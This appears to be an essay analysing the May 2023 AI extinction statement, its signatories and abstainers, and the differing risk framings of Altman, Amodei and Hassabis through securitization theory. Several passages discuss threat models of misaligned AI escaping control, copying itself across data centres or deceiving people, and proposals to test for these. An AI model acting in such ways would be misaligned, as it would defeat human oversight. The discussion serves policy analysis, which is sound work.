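| OpenAI | Sam Altman, chief executive; Ilya Sutskever, co-founder and chief scientist; Mira Murati, chief technology officer; John Schulman, co-founder | Wojciech Zaremba, co-founder; Srinivas Narayanan, vice-president of engineering |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei, chief executive; Daniela Amodei, president; Jared Kaplan, Chris Olah, Sam McCandlish and Tom Brown, co-founders | |
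| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis, chief executive; Shane Legg, co-founder and chief AGI scientist; Lila Ibrahim, chief operating officer | |
| Google | James Manyika, senior vice-president for research, technology and society; Marian Rogers Croak, vice-president for responsible AI | Jay Yagnik and Yossi Matias, vice-presidents |
| Microsoft | Kevin Scott, chief technology officer; Eric Horvitz, chief scientific officer | |
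| Inflection AI | Mustafa Suleyman, chief executive | |
| Stability AI | Emad Mostaque, chief executive | |
| xAI | | Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu, co-founders |

Many people at the three leading laboratories signed besides their heads. The copy of 31 May lists more than thirty people from Google DeepMind and about fifteen from OpenAI. The statement had first gone to a few prominent experts, including Hinton, and Roose reported that it then reached several of the major laboratories, where some employees signed. The May copy lists only two people from Microsoft, Scott and Horvitz.

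Not all of the laboratories' leaders appear on the list of signatories. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, is on neither copy, though he had put his name to the company's essay on superintelligence eight days earlier. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, is also missing from both. Their absence isn't evidence that they disagreed with the statement.

The Center listed Hinton and Bengio first. Hinton had just left Google and Bengio was a professor in Montreal, so a reader who distrusted company leaders could start with two famous scientists who had no AI product to sell. The Center also sorted the signatories into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures". It counted Hassabis and Dario Amodei among the scientists and put Altman in the other group, with a former president of Estonia and the musician Grimes. This fits the idea that a warning is more likely to succeed when the audience sees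 the speaker as an authority. The scientists could vouch for the danger as independent experts, and the executives could do so as people with an obvious reason to deny it.

### The people who stayed out

In its press release, the Center added to a list of notable signatories that "leaders from Meta have not signed", which Meyer found rather pointed. The later copy of the list includes two Meta employees, a research scientist and a director of marketing science, but none of the company's leaders.

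Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio. He called the idea of an existential threat from AI "preposterously ridiculous" (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). At a Meta event in Paris in June 2023, he told the BBC that AI would not take over the world and that the fear was "a projection of human nature on machines", as Digital Trends reported. His view is probably enough to explain why he refused to sign a statement that ranked the danger with nuclear war. But he was giving his own scientific opinion, which doesn't necessarily explain why other Meta executives stayed silent.

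Aidan Gomez, a former Google Brain researcher and the chief executive of Cohere, a Toronto company that sells language models to businesses, was nearly as blunt. *Cohere CEO calls A.I. debates on human extinction ‘absurd use of our time...’* (Mollman, 2023), published in Fortune, summarizes an interview in which he dismissed the March letter as "not plausibly implementable" and a takeover by superintelligent AI as exceptionally improbable. He wanted people to worry about networks of fake accounts that could make a fringe opinion look like a consensus, and about patients who took medical advice from a chatbot with no doctor checking it. Before the statement appeared, he had told The Logic, a Canadian business news site, that he feared "concerns informed by science fiction" might draw attention away from real harms.

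Gomez was talking about the March letter and the whole debate, not explaining why he didn't sign the May statement. But he objected to the statement's subject, so it is reasonable to infer that this was one reason. He also had a commercial interest, since a company that sells AI to businesses can gain from playing the danger down. Nervous customers are unlikely to buy more AI after hearing that it may cause human extinction. Another company may gain from playing the danger up.

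His colleague Sara Hooker, who ran Cohere for AI, the company's non-profit research laboratory, gave the most explicit reason of anyone, and it differed from his. Brownell (2023) reports in *Cohere for AI head urges ‘a more serious discussion’ on AI risk* that she told a Toronto conference she had declined to sign partly because the statement was short enough to recite in full during a panel discussion. She hoped researchers could have a more serious discussion, and thought one-paragraph statements read aloud on stages were not the kind of policymaking people needed.

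Hooker objected to the statement's brevity, which Hendrycks considered its main strength. Someone could share her objection and still fear extinction. Hendrycks and the Center seem to have wanted to show that many people were worried, and a text that nearly everyone could accept was ideal for that. But it contained no policies, so it offered very little to policymakers, whom Hooker seems to have wanted it to help.

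Other leaders talked about advanced AI without saying why they had not signed. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told WIRED in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast". That might explain why he did not sign, but he did not give it as his reason. Jensen Huang, whose company, Nvidia, makes most of the chips that developers use to train large models, told the New Yorker later that year that he had never worried about the technology.

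Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Alphabet and Google, did not sign, but his absence from the list doesn't show that he saw no serious danger. In April he had told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that the downside of AI was, "at some point, that humanity loses control of the technology it's developing". The presenter took him to be talking about disinformation and fake images, and he may have been. Taken at face value, though, the remark sounds closer to Hinton's view than to LeCun's.

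CIO Dive pointed out that nobody had signed from Amazon or from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for anyone to download, and the later copy of the list has no names from either. IBM, whose privacy chief Christina Montgomery had testified alongside Altman, has no names on the May copy and two members of its technical staff on the later one. We can't tell from the list whether executives at these companies refused to sign, never heard from the Center, or didn't get round to it.

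Musk's absence is the strangest. He had warned about AI for years and had signed the March letter, which asked for much more. The Next Web's *AI poses ‘risk of extinction,’ warn European tech luminaries* (2023) described him that day as a "notable absentee", and he is on neither copy of the list. He doesn't seem to have explained why. He may have thought the sentence too weak, disliked the other signatories, or not heard about it in time, but the list gives no grounds for choosing between these explanations.

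### Does any pattern fit?

Chief executives of specialist AI companies were more likely to sign than those of large diversified companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Stability AI did little except develop AI, and their chief executives all signed. So did the heads of some smaller specialists, such as Faculty in London and Silo AI in Finland. Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia had large businesses that did not depend on being first to AGI, and none of their chief executives signed. The chief executives of Cohere and Hugging Face did not sign either, although both companies were specialists.

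Senior people at Microsoft and Google signed while their chief executives didn't, so working for a diversified company doesn't explain who stayed out. Scott and Horvitz, for example, both signed from Microsoft. The pattern fits better if executives responsible for research signed and those responsible for the whole of a large company did not. That would include Hassabis, who ran an AI laboratory inside Alphabet and reported to a man who didn't sign. The reason may be that a head of research speaks about research, whereas investors and customers would read a sentence about extinction from Nadella as Microsoft's official position. It may also be that heads of research know more about AI and are more worried by it. With so few companies, it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

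Another possible explanation for the division is openness. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind kept the weights of their best models private. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model, alter it and remove its safeguards. Meta had shared the weights of its LLaMA language model with researchers in February 2023, and Hugging Face depended on developers who published the weights of their models. Such companies had good reason to fear rules for dangerous models, because they could not recall weights that thousands of people had already copied.

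Whether a company released its models openly is a poor guide to whether its leaders signed. Openness would explain why the leaders of Meta and Hugging Face stayed out, but Mostaque signed, and Stability AI was famous for letting anyone download its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Two people from EleutherAI, a group that builds open language models, appear on the later copy of the list. Cohere and Amazon sold access to models they had not published, and their leaders did not sign. Openness may have influenced how some executives felt about licensing, but the one-sentence statement did not mention licences.

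The remaining explanation is that people signed the statement because they believed it. This fits the splits inside companies, which theories about commercial interests don't explain well. It also fits the disagreement between LeCun and his two fellow prizewinners, who had spent decades in the same field and had access to the same evidence, and the small circle that many of the signatories came from. DeepMind's three founders, Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman, all signed, although Suleyman had by then left to start Inflection. Much of Anthropic's leadership had come from OpenAI. People who had chosen to work on AGI when most of the field thought it was a fantasy were probably more ready than others to imagine it going terribly wrong.

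Conviction doesn't fully explain who signed, either. Musk had apparently been convinced for years but didn't sign, while Schneier signed without being convinced. The bigger problem is that this explanation is hard to test, because for many signatories the main evidence that they believed the statement is that they signed it. An insincere executive could have signed as easily as a sincere one, since the statement committed him to so little. It was also only 22 words long, so finding out what Altman, Amodei and Hassabis thought they were warning about requires looking at what each of them said at greater length.

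## How did the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind describe the danger differently?

In 2023 Altman described the worst case vividly but in general terms, Amodei warned senators of a specific danger and gave a date for it, and Hassabis talked mostly about the caution and tests that powerful AI would need. They agreed that the gravest dangers would come from systems nobody had yet built, but none of them treated this as a reason to stop building.

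### Altman: "lights out", and the case for gradual release

In January 2023, four months before his Senate appearance, Altman gave an interview to Connie Loizos of StrictlyVC, a venture capital newsletter. An audience member asked him for the best and worst cases for AI. According to the *Transcript of Sam Altman’s interview touching on AI safety*, the best case he imagined was AI systems helping people discover more in one year than humanity had in seventy thousand, and a future so good that anyone who described it would "sound like a really crazy person". The bad case, which he thought was important to mention, was "lights out for all of us".

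Altman then said that in the short term he was more worried about "accidental misuse", and added that "it's not like the AI wakes up and decides to be evil". He didn't fully explain how the worst outcome would come about, or how misuse could be accidental. He may have meant that somebody would get hold of a very powerful system and do far more damage than they intended. A commenter under the transcript pointed out that misuse can overlap with bad behavior by the AI itself. If a thief stole a model from OpenAI and ran it recklessly, the company might call that misuse, but the theft would be a catastrophe for humanity only because the model itself behaved badly.

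Journalists liked the phrase. It appeared in the headline of Bove's *Sam Altman, the maker of ChatGPT, says the A.I. future is both...* (2023). In June, Shin (2023) put it under the heading "Goodbye humanity" in a Fortune collection of Altman's worries.

Altman wrote more carefully in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an essay OpenAI published on 24 February. He began with the benefits of AGI, including greater abundance and a faster-growing economy, and argued that because they were so large, stopping development forever was neither possible nor desirable. He then named two ways AI much more capable than people could do "grievous harm to the world". It might be misaligned, pursuing goals its makers did not intend, or an autocratic government might get it well before anyone else.

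In the essay's best-known sentence, Altman wrote that "we would be delighted" if people who think such risks are fictitious "turn out to be right", but that OpenAI would operate as if the risks were existential. A company can adopt this policy without expecting extinction, much as a householder can insure against fire without expecting one, so readers can't infer from it how likely Altman thought extinction was. But because the sentence describes how OpenAI will behave, it is closer to a promise, in Austin's terms, than anything in the extinction statement.

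Most of the essay defends OpenAI's practice of releasing its systems to the public as it develops them. It argues that a company can't foresee everything people will do with a model, so it should release weaker ones first and learn from the results. Gradual release would also let citizens and governments get used to the technology and write rules for it while mistakes still do little harm. Nobody would then have only "one shot to get it right" with a very powerful system.

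Altman had unintentionally given some evidence against this argument in January. He told Loizos that OpenAI had made GPT-3, an earlier language model, available years before, and had offered software developers the model behind ChatGPT for about ten months before launching the chatbot. He had expected people to see ChatGPT coming, but they hadn't, and he said he wanted to work out why he had been "miscalibrated". That two years of access prepared so few people for a chatbot is a reason to doubt that gradual release prepares society for anything larger. Altman could answer that the early access reached developers rather than the general public, and that releasing ChatGPT did get the public's attention.

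The other difficulty is that each release shows rivals what is possible and gives them a reason to hurry. The essay listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the possible harms of releasing models. It said that OpenAI would change its plans significantly if the harms outweighed the benefits, but did not explain how the company would know when that had happened.

He also told Loizos that he hoped for a short wait before AGI followed by a slow "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. He thought this combination was the safest. A slow takeoff would give people time to notice mistakes, but it is less clear why AGI would be safer if it came sooner. Altman didn't explain this in the published excerpts, and it puzzled at least one reader of the transcript.

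In the essay, Altman proposed independent audits before developers released new systems, public standards for when a developer should stop training a model, and a way for major governments to know about the largest training runs. He wrote that it might at some point be important for the leading developers to agree to limit how fast they increased their computing power.

### Amodei: one danger with a date

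Amodei testified to Blumenthal's subcommittee on 25 July, alongside Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) himself raised the question of why someone who believed the risks were so severe would develop the technology at all.

He gave three answers. First, the benefits would be profound if people could manage the risks. Second, if the United States gave up the technology, it would hand that technology's power to adversaries. Third, the best protections against powerful AI often involve powerful AI, so a company at the frontier is well placed to invent them and to warn others.

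The second answer is incomplete because Anthropic could have stopped without the United States giving anything up, since OpenAI and Google would have carried on. The third answer is about Anthropic in particular and is much stronger, but it depends on the company's safety work doing more good than its contribution to the race does harm. Altman had made a similar argument in January, when he called work on AI's capabilities and work on its safety "almost the same thing".

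Amodei then asked senators to make policy for the AI that would exist in two or three years. He said one could roughly measure a system's power by multiplying the number of chips used to train it, their speed and the effectiveness of the training methods. He estimated that the number of chips was growing by a factor of two to five each year, their speed was doubling every one to two years, and the methods were becoming about twice as efficient every year. He didn't multiply these figures for the senators, but together they give growth of roughly 6 to 20 times a year, or about 180 to 8,000 times over three years.

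That very wide range measures the resources used to train a model, and a model trained with 180 times the resources need not be 180 times better at anything. Amodei's evidence for a link between resources and ability was that he had helped document smooth improvement at OpenAI in 2018 and had watched it continue since.

He sorted the risks into three periods:

- **Short term:** problems that AI already caused or soon would, such as bias, errors, misinformation and breaches of privacy and copyright.
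- **Medium term, in two to three years:** AI good enough at science and engineering for people to misuse it for large-scale destruction, especially in biology.
- **Long term, with no date:** AI that acts with more and more independence and becomes hard to control, with a threat to "humanity as a whole" at the extreme.

Amodei most wanted the senators to think about the medium-term risks. Bloomberg News' *Anthropic's Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023) quoted his reason, that these risks had the most "alarming combination of imminence and severity".

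Amodei based his biological warning on a six-month study that Anthropic had carried out with biosecurity experts. They examined whether AI could supply specialist knowledge that an attacker could not find in textbooks or through a search engine. The systems of the time could supply some of it, but "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating from those systems, Amodei saw a "substantial risk" that AI would be able to supply all of it within two to three years if developers and governments did not put safeguards in place. Many more people would then be technically able to carry out a large-scale biological attack.

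Amodei kept the details back, offered senators a private briefing, and said the officials Anthropic had already briefed found the results "disquieting". Publishing the details would have been reckless, but withholding them meant the public had to accept the most important evidence in his testimony on the word of a company that sold AI models.

His condition about safeguards was easy to miss when he described the same risk aloud to the senators. In the passage quoted in Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing*, he goes directly from AI supplying the missing knowledge to "many more actors" carrying out attacks. A listener could have taken this for an unconditional prediction, whereas in the written version he forecasts what will happen if nobody acts.

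### What Amodei asked for

Amodei made three proposals that were meant to support one another. The first was to secure the supply chain, by which he meant everything from chipmaking machines and chips to the finished models on company servers. He said companies like his own should have to meet strict cybersecurity standards, because stealing a copy of a model has the same effect as exporting it.

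He also wanted the law to require safety tests during training and before release, and to keep a model off the market if it failed. The tests would first cover threats to national security, but they could also measure whether a system could escape human control. Several companies had just promised the White House to do some testing of this kind voluntarily, and he thought Congress could make it compulsory.

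Amodei's third proposal was to fund research on measuring AI systems, overseen by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for measurement. Nobody yet knew how to test AI as thoroughly as engineers test aircraft, so a law requiring tests might achieve little. Controlling the supply chain would protect America's lead and give the country time to regulate its own companies strictly, and better measurement would provide effective tests for those regulations to require.

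He added that such standards might cause "a substantial slowdown in AI development" because AI was so difficult to control, and that this "may be a necessary outcome". He hoped to avoid a slowdown and to see companies compete to be the first to meet the standards.

Amodei was more cautious about extinction. He admitted that the long-term risks might sound like science fiction but called them "at least potentially real". He told the senators that he had signed the extinction statement to emphasize that these risks were "a challenge humanity should not neglect". That wording is much milder than the statement itself, which named extinction and ranked it with nuclear war. He said that it was hard to make policy for such distant and abstract risks, and that dealing with nearer ones might be practice for them.

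The idea of practice is reasonable up to a point. Secure servers and compulsory tests would help against both kinds of danger, but training a model to refuse dangerous requests seems less useful as preparation for a model that pursues its own aims.

Two weeks earlier he, or at least the press, had emphasized a different danger. Oreskovic (2023), in *A.I. could become too independent for us to control*, reported his warning to a Fortune business conference under a headline about loss of control, whereas Bloomberg's headline from the Senate was about weapons.

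### The estimate of 10 to 25 per cent

On 6 October Amodei estimated the risk in an interview on *The Logan Bartlett Show*, a technology podcast. NewsBusters' *Ex-ChatGPT Researcher* (2023) quotes him as saying that the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" might be 10 to 25 per cent. NewsBusters, a conservative American site that criticizes the media, turned this into a one-in-four chance of AI "destroying humans".

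The headline gave only the top of Amodei's range and replaced a catastrophe for civilization with extinction. His words could also cover a war or epidemic that left many survivors, so his estimate for extinction alone can't have been higher than his overall figure and was probably lower. The width of the range also suggests that it was more a hunch than a calculation.

Amodei gave a similar figure two years later. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports that he was asked at a conference in September 2025 for the probability that AI would destroy humanity. He said he hated the usual term, "p(doom)", and put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 per cent. That matches the top of his earlier range, but he was again asked about the end of humanity and answered about something vaguer. The two remarks are not good evidence that his estimate rose.

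### Hassabis: caution and tests

Hassabis' first widely read warning of 2023 appeared in a TIME profile in January. He had spoken to the magazine in November 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. "I would advocate not moving fast and breaking things," he told TIME, rejecting an old Facebook motto about releasing products first and repairing the damage later. He thought AI was close to producing tools that could deeply damage human civilization. He said many of the people experimenting with it didn't realize "they're holding dangerous material".

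ChatGPT was already famous by the time readers saw this warning, and many of them probably took it as a rebuke to OpenAI. The warning was about how developers behaved and didn't describe any particular disaster.

The same profile showed how hard Hassabis found it to follow his own advice. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla researchers had worked out how to get more capability from the same computing power. He told TIME that the company's ethics board had discussed whether publishing the result would be wrong, since less careful companies could use it. DeepMind published it, partly because "we weren't the only people to know". He also thought AI researchers might soon have to share their findings less openly.

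On 2 May 2023, at a Wall Street Journal conference, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said that AGI could be "just a few years, maybe within a decade away", and that progress might speed up. Bove (2023), in *CEO of Google’s DeepMind says we could be ‘just a few years’...*, reports that he also promised that DeepMind's work on AGI would not put civilization at risk any time soon, because the company's priority was to put AI into more products. This is a strange reassurance, since a company can add AI to its products and still do dangerous work on AGI. He wanted developers to use the scientific method and run "very careful controlled experiments" to find out what their systems did. Four weeks later he signed the extinction statement. It doesn't contradict his promise, because it gives no date, but it might have startled people who had heard him at the conference.

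TIME interviewed Hassabis again later in the year and asked whether he was now more optimistic or more scared. He said he was "quite optimistic", mainly because British and American officials had begun to take the subject seriously. He was also pleased that the merger of Google's two laboratories let his researchers work with "even more intensity and pace". This did not quite contradict his January advice, since a laboratory can work fast and release slowly, but he was now putting more emphasis on speed.

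The interviewer asked Hassabis whether anything Gemini might do in testing would stop him releasing it. He said yes, though probably only several generations later. He thought the field's most urgent job was to devise tests, perhaps hundreds of them, that a system could pass to earn something like the British kitemark, a quality certificate that buyers recognize and a government could approve. The tests might check whether a system could deceive people or copy itself across data centres, but nobody could yet define such abilities precisely enough to test for them. Until a system passed, its developer would keep it back, perhaps in a sealed computing environment.

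Hassabis said the field had "a couple of years, probably, or more" before systems that needed such tests arrived, which he thought was not much time for the research involved. Amodei had placed the loss of control in the long term, without giving a date. Hassabis, the calmer of the two, therefore gave the earlier timeframe for this danger, though a vague one.

In October 2023 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had compared AI risk to climate change. By February 2025 he was using climate as a discouraging example. At a summit in Paris, he told Axios (2025) that rules for AI work only if most countries agree to them. He said "just look at climate" to explain why this seemed very difficult for the world to manage.

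### The three accounts compared

The table covers what each man said in 2023, leaving out Altman's Senate testimony.

| | Altman | Amodei | Hassabis |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is threatened? | "All of us" in the worst case | American national security first; in the long term, humanity as a whole | Human civilization |
| By what? | Accidental misuse; later, misaligned superintelligence or an autocratic government that has it first | People using AI for attacks, especially biological ones; later, AI that people cannot control | Powerful tools in careless hands; later, systems that might deceive people or copy themselves |
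| How soon? | No date for a disaster; in May, OpenAI's essay on superintelligence gave ten years as conceivable for AI beyond expert level in most fields | Two to three years for biological misuse; no date for loss of control | AGI perhaps within a decade; a couple of years or more before much stricter tests are needed |
| How likely? | No figure; success "far from guaranteed" | "Substantial risk" of biological misuse without safeguards; 10 to 25 per cent for a catastrophe on the scale of civilization | No figure |
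| What should be done? | Gradual release, outside audits, standards for stopping training, government knowledge of large training runs | A secure supply chain, compulsory tests before release, research on measurement | Controlled experiments, rigorous tests and a certificate of safety |

Some of these differences come from the settings. Altman said "lights out" to an audience interested in venture capital, which is used to hearing founders describe huge successes and failures, and he was much vaguer under oath in May. Amodei warned legislators of a threat to national security within three years, which is the kind of problem a legislature knows how to deal with. He was also sitting beside two eminent scientists who had signed the extinction statement, so he may have felt able to leave the distant future to them. Hassabis spoke to journalists and at a business conference as the head of a division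 of Google. When TIME asked how independent he was of the parent company, he defended its record and repeated its slogan, "bold and responsible".

The disagreement about releasing models looks more genuine, because it concerned how each company worked as well as what its leader said. Altman thought that developers learn what a system does by letting the public use it. Hassabis wanted them to run controlled experiments first. In his testimony, Amodei accepted Altman's premise that it was hard to discover everything a model might do wrong without releasing it widely, but he concluded that the government should pay for better tests. Altman's method is plainly easier when a model's mistakes are harmless. But gradual release works only if the early mistakes are small, and the first mistake by a model that could help with a biological attack might do great harm.

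### Where they agreed

All three men wanted somebody to test whether an AI system could escape its developers' control. Altman suggested to Senator Kennedy that models be tested for the ability to copy themselves and escape, Amodei put escape from control on his list for the government, and Hassabis told TIME about the possibility of systems copying themselves across data centres. They led rival companies and were answering different questions, so the overlap is good evidence that this worry was common among people who built such systems. It doesn't show that the worry was correct, since the three belonged to the same small community and had read many of the same arguments.

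All three were also fairly relaxed about the products they were selling. Hassabis said he was not worried about existing systems, Altman called ChatGPT "very weak and imperfect", and Amodei found only the first signs of biological risk in the models of 2023. A customer could therefore accept their warnings about future AI and still use a chatbot without feeling guilty.

The leaders of all three companies also argued, in some form, that if they held back, somebody else would go ahead. Amodei pointed to foreign adversaries. Hassabis used the argument to explain the publication of Chinchilla, and OpenAI's founders made it in May when they called superintelligence practically inevitable. The argument is stronger for some decisions than for others. Publishing a result changes little if several laboratories already know it, but a company that builds the most capable model in the world sets the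 pace that the others have to match.

### The two-to-three-year forecast after three years

Only Amodei gave a forecast with a closing date. Two to three years from his testimony was July 2025 to July 2026.

Amodei forecast what AI would be able to do, so a fair test would take a model without its safeguards and ask experts whether it now reliably supplies what the models of 2023 supplied only in part. Counting biological attacks would be a poor test, because a capable system does no harm if its developer guards it well or if nobody who wants to misuse it gets access. He had also made the forecast conditional on missing safeguards, and Anthropic had already begun to add some. If safeguards work, the number of attacks won't show whether the forecast was correct. Developers can test an unguarded model far more easily than outsiders, who can normally use only the guarded version.

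Amodei's later statements are weaker evidence. In January 2026 he published a 20,000-word essay called *The Adolescence of Technology*. Fortune (2026) noted that he had been warning about biological weapons, loss of control and job losses for years, and quoted him as writing that humanity was "about to be handed almost unimaginable power". That phrase covers AI's effects in general, and his biological forecast could have come true without the rest. A sceptic might still note that he was placing the great change in the future two and a half years after telling the Senate to expect it in two or three.

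In July 2026, Hassabis proposed an American watchdog for AI. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) describes a body with the power to screen the world's most advanced models and to coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew. In 2023, he wanted a certificate that a government could approve, and said the field had a couple of years or more to prepare the tests behind it.

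## Were these warnings attempts to make AI a security issue?

The warnings were partly attempts to make AI a security issue. Amodei's testimony comes closest to the Copenhagen School's model, because he gave senators a danger, a date and a way out. Altman proposed many remedies but hardly described the danger, while the extinction statement named the worst possible danger without proposing a remedy. Under the strict version of the model, the main reason to talk about survival is to get a government to set aside its ordinary rules, and no one asked for that in any of these cases.

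### How well each warning fits

| | Altman's testimony | Amodei's testimony | Extinction statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat to survival | "Significant harm to the world", left unexplained | Large biological attacks within two to three years; later, AI that people cannot control | Human extinction |
| Referent object | The world; public safety and national security | American national security; in the long term, humanity | Humanity |
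| Measures | Licences, tests, audits, an agency, international standards | A secure supply chain, compulsory tests, research on measurement | None |
| Audience | A Senate subcommittee, which can propose laws but not pass them | The same subcommittee | Nobody in particular |

Even the threats to survival are less clear than the warnings' reputation suggests. Altman never told the senators what might not survive. Amodei was specific about biological attacks, but a large one could kill a great many Americans without ending the United States. So the danger he wanted senators to act on soon was not clearly existential. He also described one that was, but he gave no date for it.

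The measures these leaders proposed fit the description least well. Licensing and testing are ordinary regulation, and Altman reminded senators that governments already license banks and drug manufacturers. "Global priority" isn't a specific measure, since a government could honour it by funding research or by shutting down data centres.

Floyd (2016), in *Extraordinary or ordinary emergency measures*, uses a looser standard that counts a new law as exceptional if people consider it permissible only because of the threat. A law requiring a licence to train a large AI model could meet this standard, since Congress would be unlikely to require permission to run a computation unless it feared the result. But a law requiring a licence to store explosives seems to meet it too, and few people think of that as emergency politics.

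Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells draw the line between normal politics and security politics differently. They regard a duty to report training runs and test results as normal politics, because drug and aircraft makers already have similar duties. But they think a scheme to register, monitor and control every AI system above a certain capability would probably require people to see AI as a security matter first. Altman's proposed agency is close to that line, and may be over it, because it could take licences away. The line is debatable, though, since regulators can already keep a new medicine off the market, and it isn't obvious why people would have to see AI as an emergency before regulators could have the same power over AI models.

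OpenAI's leaders did mention one plainly exceptional measure in May 2023, a global surveillance regime, which they thought might be needed to stop superintelligence. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells put mass surveillance at the extreme end of what a government might do once it had thoroughly securitized AI. But OpenAI's leaders gave the severity of this measure as a reason not to try to stop superintelligence, whereas a speaker in Wæver's model uses the threat to justify exceptional measures.

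In the three cases, warnings of graver dangers came with vaguer remedies. With so few cases, this may be partly chance, but the Center for AI Safety deliberately left remedies out of its statement.

### Moves and requests

Floyd would not call these warnings securitizing moves. She reserves that term for statements by speakers who can act on the threat themselves or order others to act. When anyone else uses the language of security, she calls it a "securitizing request". For example, a pressure group makes a request when it asks a government to treat a disease as a national emergency. The government makes a securitizing move if it agrees and promises to protect people.

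On this view, Altman and Amodei were making requests in the Senate, since neither could license anyone. But each could give orders to his own company, and Floyd explicitly allows for securitizing actors other than states. For her, a securitization is complete when the speaker identifies a threat, the speaker or a subordinate changes their behaviour, and the speaker justifies the change by citing that threat.

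Altman wrote in his February essay that OpenAI would operate as if the risks were existential. Because he ran OpenAI, this statement is closer to a securitizing move, in Floyd's sense, than anything he told the senators in his testimony. It would become a securitization only if OpenAI then changed what it did and gave the danger as its reason.

### Managing a risk instead of fighting a threat

The lack of an emergency may mean that the executives were practising a different kind of politics. In *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, Corry (2012) drew on a study of climate change to distinguish security politics from the politics of risk, or "riskification". In security politics, an outside enemy threatens something's existence, and leaders respond with exceptional measures. Riskification concerns conditions that could lead to harm, and leaders respond with permanent changes that make the thing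 they value less vulnerable and easier to govern. For a town that floods, calling out the army when the river rises would be an exceptional measure, while moving houses off the flood plain over thirty years would be a permanent change.

Corry treats riskification as an alternative to securitization. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, who also draw on a climate policy book by Diez, von Lucke and Wellmann, treat it as a milder form of securitization, which they call "risk-based". They contrast both forms with normal politics, where people weigh an issue against other goods and compromise. So whether a warning about risk counts as an attempt to make AI a security issue depends partly on whose definitions one uses.

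Altman's testimony fits the risk reading well, because he named no enemy and wanted licences and tests that would continue indefinitely. Amodei mixed the politics of risk with the politics of threat. His warnings about attackers, foreign adversaries and a short deadline used the language of threat, but his proposal to fund better measurement could have come from any safety inspection agency.

Climate change had already troubled Wæver, the theory's founder, as a similar case. In the E-International Relations essay *Climate Change, Environmental Security Studies and the Morality of Climate Security*, Floyd reports Wæver's observation that people who called climate change a security issue mostly wanted a binding treaty, which is part of normal politics. They used the language of survival to seek an ordinary political result, and OpenAI's proposal for an international agency modeled on the IAEA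 looks much the same.

The risk reading fits extinction poorly, however. Risk managers accept that they can't remove every danger, and they expect to learn from failures, as flood planners learn from past floods. No one could learn from human extinction. A small risk also accumulates if people tolerate it indefinitely. A one per cent chance of extinction in each decade adds up to nearly ten per cent over a century. Anyone who really believed the 22-word sentence would have some reason to want more than good risk management.

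Floyd objects to Corry's distinction for a different reason. She thinks it lets a scholar decide whether somebody is "doing" security or risk without asking how that person sees it. The objection has some force for Amodei, who explicitly told the senators that he was talking about national security. It would be odd to say he was talking about risk instead because the remedies he proposed were too mild.

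### What a study of 25 texts found

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells looked for both kinds of language in 25 American texts from government bodies, scientific and technical organizations, and the press. They labelled passages with thirty codes, such as "regulation" and "adversary". They counted how often each code appeared, checked which codes appeared together, and then read the passages in context. They took urgent calls to act and explicit mentions of security threats as signs of threat-based securitization. Signs of the risk-based kind included discussion of underlying causes and of traditional regulation.

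The government texts differed sharply. In President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, "regulation" made up about 20 per cent of the codes the researchers assigned, and "militarization" under 2 per cent. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, "regulation" made up about 3 per cent and "militarization" about 11 per cent, and the researchers counted 696 references to China. The scientific and technical texts mostly presented AI as a danger to all humanity. One exception was a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee and the founder of an AI investment firm, who wanted to protect the "free world" from rivals such as China.

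The researchers classified the extinction statement as threat-based because it mentions extinction, compares AI to nuclear war and, in their reading, calls for urgent action. This classification is questionable by their own criteria. The statement names no adversary and sets no deadline. It uses "risk" or "risks" twice and never uses "threat", and "mitigating" is a term from risk management.

They put three statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings of scientists, in the risk-based group, although at least one of these also mentions "existential risks to humanity". The main difference seems to be that the scientists also recommended research and international governance. The 22-word text had little room for recommendations, which may have helped make it look like a call to arms.

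The study is only indirect evidence about the company leaders. It lists no testimony by Altman or Amodei among its sources, so we can't use it to judge whether they sounded more like the scientists or the security commission. The leaders are represented by a sentence that they signed but another organization wrote, and counting codes is much less informative for a single sentence than for a long government report. Because the researchers selected government documents that already discussed AI in connection with security or risk, their figures don't show how common such talk was in government as a whole.

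### Speaking for humanity

Most of the scientific texts were examples of macrosecuritization, which means presenting a threat to something larger than a state, here humanity, as a security issue. Buzan and Wæver (2009), in *Macrosecuritization and security constellations*, explain why their school had paid little attention to such cases. States and similar groups easily come to see each other as threats, but a speaker who wants to protect everybody has difficulty finding an audience, partly because no parliament represents humanity.

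In *Existential Security* (2020), the political scientist Nathan Sears proposed a security policy centred on human survival. He defined its subject as human-made dangers that could cause anything from the collapse of civilization to human extinction, so a collapse that most people survived would qualify. Sears later wrote a dissertation on why states so often fail to deal with such dangers. According to its abstract, reprinted in the memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, the central factor is whether the great powers agree or compete.

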